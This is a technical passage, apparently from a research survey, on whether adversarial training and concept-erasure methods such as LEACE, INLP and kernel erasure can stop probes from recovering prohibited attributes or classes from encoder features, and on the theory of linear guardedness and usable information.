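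Adding adversaries also made training unstable. With five adversaries, accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five epochs, and with ten the encoder never learned the task. Combining the methods, for example by using ensembles of wider adversaries, brought no further gain, and neither did giving the adversary new random weights every few epochs.

In a second set of experiments, Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlated in the encoder's training data, as they might be in practice. They then trained and tested a fresh probe on balanced data. It scored 23.5 points above chance with no defence and 10.6 with one adversary. The margin nearly doubled to 20.8 with two adversaries, then fell to 17.9 with three and 8.6 with five.

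### Whether the leak reaches other data

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned part of these results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the gender and age experiments with test tweets from authors who didn't appear in the training set. After adversarial training, fresh probes scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still significantly better than chance. They then applied the same probes to other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Most scores were within about a point of 50%, though the age probe reached 55.1% on blogs.

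Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns specific to one sample. This was also true of probes on the ordinary encoder, which had no defence, since they too fell close to chance on new collections. Barrett and colleagues point out that their results are therefore little evidence of whether adversarial training works. They did not repeat the race experiments, where the leak had grown on unseen tweets.

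The finding matters for domain restrictions because an attacker usually wants to classify pictures from outside the training set. EncoderLock's tests train and score each probe on the same collection, which may overstate how well a probe would work for an attacker in practice. For example, a tank classifier would be of limited use if it worked only on pictures from the source the attacker trained it on.

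### Adversaries that have to differ

Several adversaries may add little if they all learn the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, tried to prevent this with an extra penalty:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \neq j} \left\| h_{A_i}^{\top} h_{A_j} \right\|_F^2$$

Here h_{A_i} is the hidden features that adversary i computes from the encoder's output. The norm sums the squares of all the entries in the product, so the penalty is zero when the two adversaries' features are orthogonal. This forces each adversary to predict the attribute in a different way. The encoder trains against the average of the adversaries' losses, which avoids the extra pressure on it that comes from summing them, as Elazar and Goldberg do.

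Han and colleagues used tweets labeled with one of two dialects and one of two sentiments, and made dialect and sentiment correlated in the training data. They trained two new layers on top of a frozen pretrained encoder, DeepMoji, then tried to predict dialect from the output of those layers with a linear classifier. Chance accuracy was 50%. The table shows averages over ten runs. The last column is the difference between the two dialect groups in true positive rate, the share of one sentiment class that the model classifies correctly.

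| Training | Dialect from features | Dialect from the model's final scores | Sentiment accuracy | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 85.6 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 31.8 |
| One adversary | 84.3 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 13.0 |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 85.3 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 12.0 |
| Three adversaries with the penalty | 84.5 | 61.1 | 74.5 | 8.4 |

The varied adversaries made the sentiment classifier fairer and its training more stable. Without the penalty, the adversaries tended to learn similar features despite different random starts. But a new linear classifier could still predict dialect from the sentiment classifier's features with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 84.3% after training with one adversary. That difference is well within the variation between runs. Increasing the number of adversaries from three to five or eight did not substantially improve accuracy or fairness.

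The first column of scores is the relevant one for a domain restriction, because the attacker replaces the owner's classifier. Han and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested gives meaningful privacy, and blame this partly on the fixed encoder. Their best result on the features, 66.6%, came from repeatedly training a linear classifier and removing the directions it relies on, without adversarial training. The test classifier was also linear, so we don't know how well a nonlinear one would do.

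### Restarting the adversary

Training a new classifier partway through is an older practice than EncoderLock. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2018) describes it for a system that alters video so that software can recognise actions but not private facts about the people shown. When privacy stops improving, the researchers reset the classifier that predicts the private attribute to random weights and freeze everything else. They train this new classifier until it predicts the attribute well before resuming adversarial training.

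The same paper proposes an ensemble in which each update works against only the most confident adversary. Unlike adding or averaging the losses, this prevents several weak adversaries from masking a strong one. Researchers can also combine the ensemble with restarts.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition*, call the underlying difficulty the "∀ challenge", after the logical symbol for "for all". Their ideal is an anonymiser that works against every classifier in a family P, which means making the worst case over P as harmless as possible:

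$$\min_{f_A,\, f_T} \Big[ L_T\big(f_T(f_A(X)), Y_T\big) + \gamma \sup_{f_B \in P} J_B\big(f_B(f_A(X)), Y_B\big) \Big]$$

The anonymiser f_A alters the video X, f_T performs the permitted task with labels Y_T, and f_B predicts the private labels Y_B. L_T is the error on the permitted task. J_B is the negative of the adversary's error, so it rises as the adversary improves, and γ sets the weight on privacy. P contains infinitely many classifiers, so nobody can search it completely. Wu and colleagues replace it with a neural network of fixed structure, then add restarts and ensembles to cover more of P. They report that both additions help against unseen classifiers, but describe them as approximations and leave better methods to future work.

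EncoderLock's alternation closely resembles these restarts, since both train a new probe on a frozen encoder before the next update. Elazar and Goldberg's unsuccessful restarts only gave the adversary new weights at intervals. If the encoder kept changing as usual, the new adversary would soon have been adjusting to a changing encoder, just as the old one had. That may be why restarting didn't help them, though they don't report separate figures for it.

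EncoderLock's stopping rule also avoids the mistake that Elazar and Goldberg exposed, because it relies on a fresh probe's score. In their experiment, the rule would have used 56.0% instead of 49.0%.

Elazar and Goldberg trained every weight in their encoder, while EncoderLock changes at most 10,000 by default. If information leaked in Han and colleagues' experiments partly because the encoder was fixed, EncoderLock's limit could also leave information in place. But EncoderLock can change weights in any layer, whereas Han and colleagues left their encoder, DeepMoji, unchanged.

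### Recovering a censored attribute

A new probe can still miss information if it is trained much like the adversary. Song and Shmatikov tested censored encoders first with new probes that had the adversary's architecture, then with an attack they call de-censoring. They trained each encoder against a single adversary, so their experiments concern the quality of the later attack, not the number of adversaries used in training.

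In de-censoring, the attacker trains a separate model on their own labelled inputs to predict the hidden attribute. They then train a one-layer network to convert the censored features of each input so that they approximate the uncensored features the separate model computes for the same input. At the same time, they train another classifier to predict the attribute from the converted features. When the attacker later observes a censored vector from an input they have never seen, they convert it and run the classifier on the result.

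The table gives accuracies in percent. "Majority" is the score for always choosing the most common value of the attribute.

| Data, hidden attribute | Majority | No censoring | Censored: new probe | Censored: de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, age group | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| UTKFace photographs, race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 |
| FaceScrub photographs, identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 40.4 |
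| Places365 photographs, scene type | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Tweets, author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 |
| Yelp reviews, author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 |

On UTKFace, de-censoring recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that adversarial training had removed. Converting a vector can't add information to it, so the ordinary probe must have missed information that was already there. The converter and classifier together amount to a slightly deeper probe. The main difference is that the attacker gives the converter a detailed target for every training input, while an ordinary probe gets only a label.

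On FaceScrub, de-censoring reached 40.4%, higher than the ordinary probe got from the uncensored encoder. Part of the gain must therefore come from the attack being stronger in general, not from undoing the censorship. A fair measure of what adversarial training removed would require applying the same attack to both encoders.

Strengthening the censoring by increasing the adversary's weight didn't stop the leakage. On FaceScrub and Twitter, it hurt performance on the permitted task and barely affected leakage. It made leakage worse on UTKFace and Yelp. Measured leakage also depended on the test probe. An earlier study by other researchers had found less leakage using logistic regression, which Song and Shmatikov note is weaker than the adversary used in training.

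Song and Shmatikov also tried censoring without an adversary, by directly limiting how much information the features carry about the input and the attribute. This did better on some data. On Places365, a new probe scored 2.3%, and de-censoring raised this only to 3.1%. Accuracy on the permitted task, telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones, fell from 91.4% to 89.8%. But on photographs of people's heads, the method cut accuracy on the permitted task, identifying the person, from 77.3% to 29.6% and still left most of the leak.

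Song and Shmatikov's re-purposing experiments are closer to domain restriction, because the attacker could train a model from scratch. In the FaceScrub experiment, the attacker re-purposes a gender classifier to identify people. When Song and Shmatikov censored only the last layer, attackers who used earlier layers still beat training from scratch by up to about 7 points. Moderate censoring of the first layer removed nearly all of this advantage, whichever layer the attacker started from. It lowered performance on the gender task by 1.7 points, but censoring the first layer at the highest strength lowered it by 45 points.

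These results come from one dataset and one way of training the attacker's model.

### The claim for repeatedly updated classifiers

Wang, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) are more optimistic in *InfoScrub*. Their system edits photographs of faces to reverse an attribute, such as blonde hair or eyeglasses, and a later stage aims to make the attribute uncertain. They say that updating the classifiers used in training on the edited images helps the system generalise to new ones.

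Their own comparison gives this claim little support. They tested edited images on a separate network, ResNet-18, for ten attributes. When the training classifier learned only from real photographs, ResNet-18 still recognised the original attribute 37% of the time on average. When the training classifier also learned from edited images, the average rose to 47%, and the result was worse for seven of the ten attributes. The average fell to 15% only after they added a pair of classifiers that judge the addition and the removal of an attribute separately. They didn't test this pair without training on edited images, so the comparison doesn't show how much that training contributed.

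ResNet-18 was also a much weaker test than a fresh probe, because it had trained on real photographs and never on edited ones. For the attribute "male", it agreed with the original label only 3.8% of the time, so an attacker who knew about the editing could reverse its answers and be right 96.2% of the time. The second stage is meant to prevent this by making the classifier uncertain, but the classifier used to test it hadn't trained on edited images either.

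### Results from 2026

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues found the same kind of leak in biological data (*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, 2026). They trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, while an adversary learned to predict each sample's sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset from the network's features. At each step they updated the adversary five times with the encoder frozen, then the encoder twice, which gave the adversary more chance to keep up than in simultaneous training.

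During training, the adversary's predictions became less related to the true attributes. Yet a logistic regression trained afterwards on the finished features recovered considerably more information about those attributes than a baseline with shuffled labels. Recovery usually fell as Paul and colleagues increased the adversary's weight, but not steadily, and some information remained.

Possible reasons named by Paul and colleagues include an adversary with too little capacity and attributes that are related to age. Capacity seems the less likely reason, because the adversary had several layers and logistic regression is far simpler. A relation to age would be harder to avoid. If one dataset consisted mostly of old mice, features that predicted age well would also help predict the dataset. Domain restriction largely avoids this problem, because the owner doesn't need to preserve a permitted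 task on prohibited inputs.

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examines language models that summarise health records and also export internal vectors. In one test, the researchers trained against a two-layer adversary to hide the patient's recorded gender in the last token's vector. A logistic regression then recovered gender less well from that vector, and summary quality was maintained, but the researchers caution against concluding that recovery fell to chance. Both the leak and the benefit of training varied between vectors. An owner who trains against probes on one encoder output would therefore have to test every other output that an attacker can read.

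## When can a finite set of probes vouch for a whole family of classifiers?

One linear probe can be enough to judge the whole family of linear probes, provided its training has reached the lowest possible loss. No comparable check exists for probes with several layers, and even many failed probes are weak evidence that the next one will fail.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

When an owner claims that a restriction works, the claim covers every probe in some family. A single probe that classifies held-out prohibited images well refutes the claim by showing that the features contain class information that someone can extract. But a probe that does badly is evidence only about one architecture, trained in one way on one sample. After Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had fallen to chance, a new probe with the same architecture still did better.

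A success is also still informative when the attacker has tried many probes. Suppose a probe scores 60% on 2,007 held-out images, the size of the USPS test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, its accuracy on further images of the same kind is at least 57.3%, with 95% confidence. If the attacker trained a hundred probes and chose the best by its score on those same images, the lower bound drops only to 55.6%. No similar calculation bounds the accuracy of the next probe after a hundred have failed.

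### What fixed probes can miss

Suppose an encoder produces 512 features and there are ten prohibited classes. A linear probe computes ten scores, but its probabilities depend only on the differences between those scores. The probe therefore responds to at most nine directions in feature space, and moving a feature vector at right angles to all nine doesn't change the probabilities. If the owner holds 56 such probes fixed while changing the encoder, together they respond to at most 56 × 9 = 504 directions. That leaves at least eight directions in which the features can vary without affecting any of the probes.

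Two directions are enough to carry all the class information. Suppose the ten classes lie at ten evenly spaced points on a circle, and a new probe uses each point's position as the weight vector for its class. Each point then gets its highest score for its own class, so the new probe classifies every image correctly, even though the other 56 probes may give every prohibited image the same answer.

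With 57 probes, the count of directions reaches 513, so there may be no direction that every probe misses, but the owner still has no proof for the whole family. An encoder that swaps the features of 3s and 8s makes a fixed probe mislabel both digits, even if the probe responds to both clusters. Wider probes have the same limitation. A probe with 256 hidden units can respond to 256 directions, so two of them could cover all 512 and still mislabel the inputs.

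This argument shows what is possible despite 56 failures, not what training will produce. EncoderLock's limit on changed weights might rule out such a circle. The argument also applies only to fixed probes. A fresh linear probe, properly trained after the last change to the encoder, would detect the circle, so that final probe is stronger evidence than all the earlier ones.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) tries to erase a concept from a language model's vectors by training a linear classifier, deleting the directions it uses, and repeating. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's vectors. INLP deleted 360 of 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, while their own method deleted 17. Even after INLP's 20 rounds, a classifier could still predict parts of speech more accurately than always guessing the most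 common one.

INLP needs so many rounds because a classifier's weights rarely point exactly along the difference between the class means. If two class means differ by δ and INLP deletes the unit direction w, the remaining difference is δ − (w·δ)w. This is zero only if w and δ are parallel, so the next classifier can usually use the difference that remains.

### Covering every linear probe

The owner could try to test enough linear probes that every other one is close to a tested probe. Suppose the probes have two classes and no constant term, their weight vectors have length at most B, and the feature vectors have length at most R. Two probes with weights w and w′ then give scores that differ by at most R‖w − w′‖, and their cross-entropy losses differ by no more than their scores do. If every tested probe has a loss of at least 0.6, and every possible probe's scores are within ε of a tested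 probe's scores, then no probe of this kind has a loss below 0.6 − ε.

A standard bound says that this many probes are enough:

$$\left(1 + \frac{2BR}{\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

For d = 512 features, even a loose tolerance of ε = 0.1BR, a tenth of the largest possible score, gives a bound of 21⁵¹², or about 10⁶⁷⁷, probes. Fewer may be enough, but comparing volumes shows that the owner would need at least (BR/ε)^d, which is 10⁵¹². With ten classes, the exponent is nine times as large. If the features varied in only ten directions, the two-class bound would still be about 17 trillion probes.

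### Using convexity instead

Testing every neighbourhood separately ignores the shape of the loss. For a linear probe trained with cross-entropy, the loss F is a convex function of the probe's parameters θ, so it never falls below any of its tangents:

$$F(\theta) \ \ge\ F(\hat\theta) + \nabla F(\hat\theta)\cdot(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters θ̂, the last term disappears, and no linear probe has a lower loss on the same data than the trained one. This single probe can therefore replace 10⁶⁷⁷ probes.

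Training rarely brings the gradient exactly to zero, but the inequality still guarantees that any probe within a distance D of θ̂ has a loss of at least F(θ̂) − D‖∇F(θ̂)‖. The owner can calculate this bound to see whether the failure of the probe at θ̂ means that every probe within that distance also fails.

In the earlier example, a feature equals 1,000.01 for every 3 and 999.99 for every 8, with equal numbers of each. A probe with all its parameters at zero has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and a gradient of only 0.005, so its training might look finished. But a probe that separates the digits with scores of 1 and −1 needs a weight of 100 and a constant of −100,000. To include that probe, D must be at least 100,000, and the lower bound on the loss becomes 0.69 − 500, which rules out nothing. If the owner rescales the feature to 1 and −1, the gradient at the same starting point is 0.5,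 so the probe has plainly not finished training.

Convexity also covers probes that are linear in some fixed transformation of the features, including kernel probes trained with a convex loss. The guarantee then applies only to the chosen kernel.

### Sampling error

A bound on the loss for the tested images does not by itself bound the loss for the attacker's images. The VGG-11 encoder supplies about 25,000 features, and the USPS test set has 2,007 images. Because the features outnumber the images, some linear probe would almost certainly label all 2,007 correctly even if the features were random numbers. The lowest loss on those images would then be zero, which gives the owner no information about the loss on new ones. The owner needs many more images than features, or a limit on the probe's weights.

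With such a limit, a standard result from learning theory applies to the whole family at once. With 95% confidence, no probe's loss on new images from the same source is lower than its measured loss by more than

$$\frac{2BR}{\sqrt{n}} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of images and c is the largest loss that any allowed probe can have on one image. For two classes, let BR be 10, which makes c about 10. With 10,000 images, the allowance is 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32. If the best allowed probe has a measured loss of 0.69, then none has a true loss below 0.37. With 729 images, a tenth of the USPS training set, the first term alone is 0.74, so the owner can conclude nothing.

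### Equal class means

Belrose and colleagues proved a much simpler test for whether linear probes can learn anything. No predictor of the form b + Wx beats the best constant prediction, under any non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction, if and only if every class has the same mean feature vector. They call this property linear guardedness.

Equal class means are sufficient because of Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average prediction, which for a linear predictor is its prediction at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, this prediction is the same for every class, so a constant predictor that always outputs it does at least as well.

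To see that equal means are also necessary, it is enough to look at cross-entropy. The best constant prediction gives each class i its frequency, p_i. At that point, the gradient with respect to the weights for class i is

$$p_i\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]\big)$$

where X is the feature vector and Z the class. If the constant can't be improved, this gradient must be zero, so the class mean equals the overall mean.

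An owner with ten types of military vehicle could therefore assess every linear probe, apart from sampling error, by comparing the ten types' mean vectors. The erasure method LEACE makes these means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. It rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the directions that correlate with the labels, and reverses the rescaling. For ten classes, it deletes at most nine directions. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

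The guarantee depends on which classes are labelled. If all ten vehicle types have the same mean, any combination of them has that mean too, so the guarantee also covers an attacker who only wants to separate tracked vehicles from wheeled ones. It does not cover an attacker who wants to tell two models of tank apart, because their means can differ even if the average over all tanks matches the other classes.

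### What XOR shows about linear guarantees

The XOR ("exclusive or") example shows how much class information can remain when the class means are equal. It has two features and four equally common points, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in class A and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in class B. Both class means are (0, 0), so no linear probe can get its cross-entropy below 0.69, the loss of a constant prediction.

But a linear threshold can still classify 75% of the points correctly. Answering A when x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive, and B otherwise, gets every point right except (−1, −1). This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns average scores and losses, not the number of correct answers. The A points score 1 and −3, the B points both score −1, and the average is −1 in each class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that when class means are equal, a linear score can still be informative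 by AUROC, a measure of how well scores rank one class above another.

Accuracy can be even higher. Suppose that on some feature, 99% of class A has the value 1 and the other 1% has −99, while 99% of class B has −1 and the other 1% has 99. Both means are zero, and a threshold at zero is right 99% of the time. Ordinary cross-entropy training would miss this threshold because a few extreme values cancel the rest. An attacker who first limited each value to the range from −1 to 1 would find it easily.

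For XOR, a probe with two hidden units classifies every point correctly. One unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the other max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their sum is 2 for both A points and 0 for both B points. An attacker can also use linear probes by splitting the points by x₂ and training a separate probe for each group. Where x₂ is 1, the A point has x₁ = 1 and the B point has x₁ = −1. Where x₂ is −1, these values are swapped. An attacker could similarly sort vehicle photographs by camera angle and train a linear probe for each angle.

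*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a test for this kind of leak. The researchers fit separate linear probes within each class of the permitted task and train a nonlinear probe on all the data. They interpret their main results as evidence about linear leakage, not about complete removal.

### Why hidden layers break the guarantee

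The XOR network also shows why the loss is no longer convex once a probe has a hidden layer. If we subtract 1 from the sum of the two hidden units, A points score 1 and B points score −1, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.31. Swapping the two hidden units changes the parameters but not the outputs, so the loss stays at 0.31. Halfway between these two settings, the weights into both hidden units cancel to zero, so the network gives every point a score of −1 and its loss is 0.81. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

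Without convexity, a zero gradient at one parameter setting is no evidence about the others. This network has a zero gradient and a loss of 0.69 when all its parameters are zero, though other settings classify every point correctly. The owner can train from many random starts and keep the best result, but this gives only a lower limit on what the attacker can achieve.

### Does protection carry from one kernel to another?

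Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tested whether blocking one family of nonlinear classifiers would block others. They tried to remove from GloVe word vectors the information that marks a word as male-biased or female-biased. Before removal, probes with every kernel they tested predicted this label with more than 99% accuracy.

A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors, and a kernel probe is linear in a feature space defined by the kernel. In that space, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a projection to delete one direction while a linear predictor was trained to recover the label. They then trained a network to map the result back to ordinary word vectors and attacked those vectors with new probes. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent, averaged over several settings of the erasing kernel. When an attacking probe used the same type of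 kernel as the erasure, its settings were different, except in the first column of scores and for kernels that have no settings.

| Kernel used for erasure | Attack: same kernel and settings | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 55 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 59 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 61 | 97 |
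| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 54 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 93 | 89 | 65 | 97 |
| Equal mix of all five | 49 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 58 | 97 |

Protection mostly disappeared when the attacker switched to a different kernel, and even when the attacker kept a polynomial kernel but changed its settings. A network with one hidden layer recovered the label 97% of the time, whichever kernel Ravfogel and colleagues had used for erasure. The mix of five kernels protected no better than the individual kernels, which is discouraging for an owner who hopes a varied pool will protect against probes outside it. The sigmoid probe scored 49% in every row, so an evaluator who had tried only that probe would have missed these failures.

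Spectral removal has a similar limit. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, measure how strongly each direction in feature space varies with the label and delete the strongest ones. On word vectors labelled by gender, deleting two directions cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after 30 directions were deleted. A kernel version cut the accuracy of polynomial and Gaussian classifiers to 44.5% and 50.2%, but Shao et al. acknowledge that removal works only against a specific class of classifiers.

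Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space stops attackers who use linear classifiers in that space. Other attackers can still use nonlinear patterns there, so in effect the XOR problem returns after the kernel transformation.

### Matching distributions instead of means

Newer methods try to match the classes' full distributions, not just their means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) minimises the MMD between classes, whereas NTL increases it between domains. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two classes is zero only if their distributions are identical.

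Saillenfest and Lemberger set their kernel's width to the average distance between vectors. Two vectors at that distance then have a similarity of about 0.61, which avoids the NTL kernel's weak response to distant clusters. But training doesn't bring the MMD exactly to zero, and the class means may still differ enough for a linear probe to tell the classes apart. One version of their method therefore applies LEACE first.

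Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, reduces the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) in stages while trying to preserve useful information. HSIC sums the squared strengths of the relationships between smooth functions of the features and functions of the label. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the features and the label are statistically independent. They tested each result with several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator brought this accuracy close to chance on all three datasets, whereas the best competing method left it 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether they had fine-tuned the language model.

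This is better evidence than a list of failed probes, because HSIC measures dependence without committing to one classifier. But the owner must estimate it from a finite sample. Akbari and colleagues explain that the smoothness requirement is essential because a sufficiently complicated function can appear to show a relationship even in independent data. The same requirement means that the estimate could miss a very irregular relationship.

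In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce vectors independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the original from those vectors plus the concept label. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and independence holds across the whole population, the vectors reveal nothing about the concept and keep as much other information as possible. The theorem adds only the second part, since the first restates the independence assumption. They also say that training on a finite sample may not meet these conditions.

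Researchers have mostly applied all three methods to gender and race in text. To use one for a domain restriction, an owner would have to make the prohibited classes alike without hurting performance on the source domain, and none of these experiments tests that. A separate question is whether any method can withstand an attacker who can use any classifier.

### What a retained pool would add

Because EncoderLock keeps only the latest probe, information could move back and forth between two features, A and B. This resembles a game in which the owner chooses where to put the information and the attacker chooses where to look. If each player responds only to the other's last move, they can repeat the same moves forever.

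Fictitious play is a remedy in which each player responds to the whole history of the other's moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a two-player game with finitely many moves, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies of their moves approach an optimal mixture. In the A-or-B game, both players end up choosing each feature half the time, and an attacker who has to guess is right half the time.

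An owner can't use that mixture directly, because they release one encoder and the attacker then trains a probe on it. If the released encoder has the information in A, the attacker will find it there, no matter how often training put it in B. Averaging the weights of two encoders doesn't help either, because the result generally won't behave like a mixture of the two. The linear version of the game that Ravfogel and colleagues build on is easier because they also allow averages of projections as moves.

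What the owner can take from fictitious play is the record of past moves. In training, this means keeping the old probes in a pool, so that the encoder has to defeat all of them. Let S(φ, θ) be the success of probe θ on encoder φ, leaving source accuracy aside, and let φ′ be the current encoder. Then

$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\theta\,\in\,\text{pool}} S(\phi,\theta)\ \le\ \min_{\phi}\max_{\text{all }\theta} S(\phi,\theta)\ \le\ \max_{\text{all }\theta} S(\phi',\theta)$$

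The left side is the best any encoder could do against the pool, and the right side is how well the best probe in the family does against the current encoder. If the two are close, no other encoder would be much safer against that family. Adding a probe to the pool can raise the left side but never lower it, so further rounds don't undo the owner's earlier progress.

If the probes are linear and success is measured by loss, the owner can calculate the right side for a given set of images by training one probe to its optimum. The left side is harder to calculate because training a deep encoder may not find the best one. The owner can therefore learn how well this encoder resists linear probes, but may not learn whether a better encoder exists.

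A retained pool can't replace the fresh probe, because a uniform shift of the prohibited features could defeat every old probe without hindering a new one. Storage may also limit the pool's size. At four bytes per parameter, a hundred of the smallest probes in Ding and colleagues' tests would take about 100 megabytes, and a hundred of the largest about 54 gigabytes. If the probes have several layers, the owner can't be sure of having found the best one, so the right side may be higher than it appears, and a small measured gap may only mean that the latest probe trained badly.

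## Can anything be guaranteed against an attacker free to use any classifier?

A guarantee against every classifier is possible only if the features carry no information about the prohibited labels, as when an encoder gives every tank picture the same vector. But information is the wrong thing to measure when the attacker already has the pictures, because the pictures contain all the information the features do. The encoder can help this attacker only by making the labels easier to learn, and it is much harder to prove that it doesn't do so.

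### Any difference between vectors is enough in principle

Suppose an encoder f never gives the same vector to two pictures with different labels. Let g(z) be the label of the pictures whose vector is z. Each z has only one such label, so g is a function, and g(f(x)) is the correct label for every picture x. This holds however small the differences between the vectors are.

Encoders can output more than enough bits to give different pictures different features. A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, takes up 6,272 bits, while 512 features of 32 bits each take up 16,384. But an image network may still give different pictures the same features. VGG-11, for example, replaces negative values with zero, which can remove the differences between inputs.

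Stronger results exist for language models. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, because, ignoring rounding, there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under certain conditions transformer language models give different texts different representations, both before and after training. They also ran billions of tests on six models and found no two texts with the same representation. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that this holds only for real inputs. Some of a transformer's components merge different values, so an artificial input that produces the right output may look nothing like the original.

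Features are safe against every classifier only if they are statistically independent of the label. The lowest cross-entropy any classifier can reach is H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the feature vector Z is known. This equals H(Y), the uncertainty without the features, only if Y and Z are independent.

An owner who wants to limit an attacker's accuracy can accept slightly less than full independence between the features and the class. With two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy is (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the total variation distance between the two classes' feature distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of feature vectors under the two distributions. If δ is 0.1, no classifier can exceed 55% accuracy.

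The owner can't determine δ from a sample, because a lookup table can label any set of distinct vectors correctly, even if they are pure noise. Any guarantee has to come from the way the encoder works.

### A classifier can exist and be impossible to find

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string that looks random, and two files practically never get the same string. If an encoder returned the hash of each prohibited picture, some function would still recover the vehicle type from the hash, but an attacker with a thousand labelled hashes would learn nothing about the next one. The encoder would therefore be useless for the prohibited domain.

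*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models. Each set of internal vectors comes from only one text, so recovery has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how large the gap can be. They measured how well classifiers could predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. If each BERT vector identifies its word, as they assume, a classifier could look up that word's fastText vector, so BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's. They trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best, but training didn't find that classifier, and BERT did no better than fastText in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the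 part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

How hard a function is to learn also depends on what the attacker thinks to try. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses parity as an example. Suppose each feature vector is 512 random bits, and the label depends on whether a secret subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the subset has at least two bits, a linear probe learns nothing, and probes with several layers may do no better. But an attacker who guesses the form of the rule can write each labelled example as a linear equation and solve for the subset. Slightly more than 512 examples are almost certainly enough.

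If a tenth of the labels were wrong, this method would fail, and no efficient replacement is known. Cryptographers base some encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists. An encoder's owner could rely on such an assumption, but only by designing the features around it. Ordinary training gives no reason to think that a restricted encoder's features are this hard to learn from.

### What an attacker with the pictures can gain

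The mutual information I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) is the average amount by which the features reduce uncertainty about the label. By the data-processing inequality, it can't exceed the information in the original picture X. To see why, split the information that X and Z give together in two ways:

$$I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X\mid Z)$$

The encoder computes Z from X alone, so once the attacker has X, Z adds nothing and I(Y;Z|X) is zero. The last term can't be negative. Therefore

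$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

The tank customer in the opening example already has every picture, so they gain no information from either the original encoder or the restricted one. Judged by mutual information alone, even the original encoder is harmless, but its owner clearly thinks it can do harm.

No change to the encoder can guarantee protection against every classifier, because an attacker with unlimited labels and computing power could learn the best possible one directly from pixels. The owner is concerned about an attacker with a few hundred pictures and a small budget, so the measure of what that attacker gains must take those limits into account.

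### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family of classifiers V that someone is able to use. The family must include classifiers that ignore their input. Then

$$H_V(Y\mid X) = \inf_{h \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log h(Y\mid X)\big], \qquad I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y\mid X)$$

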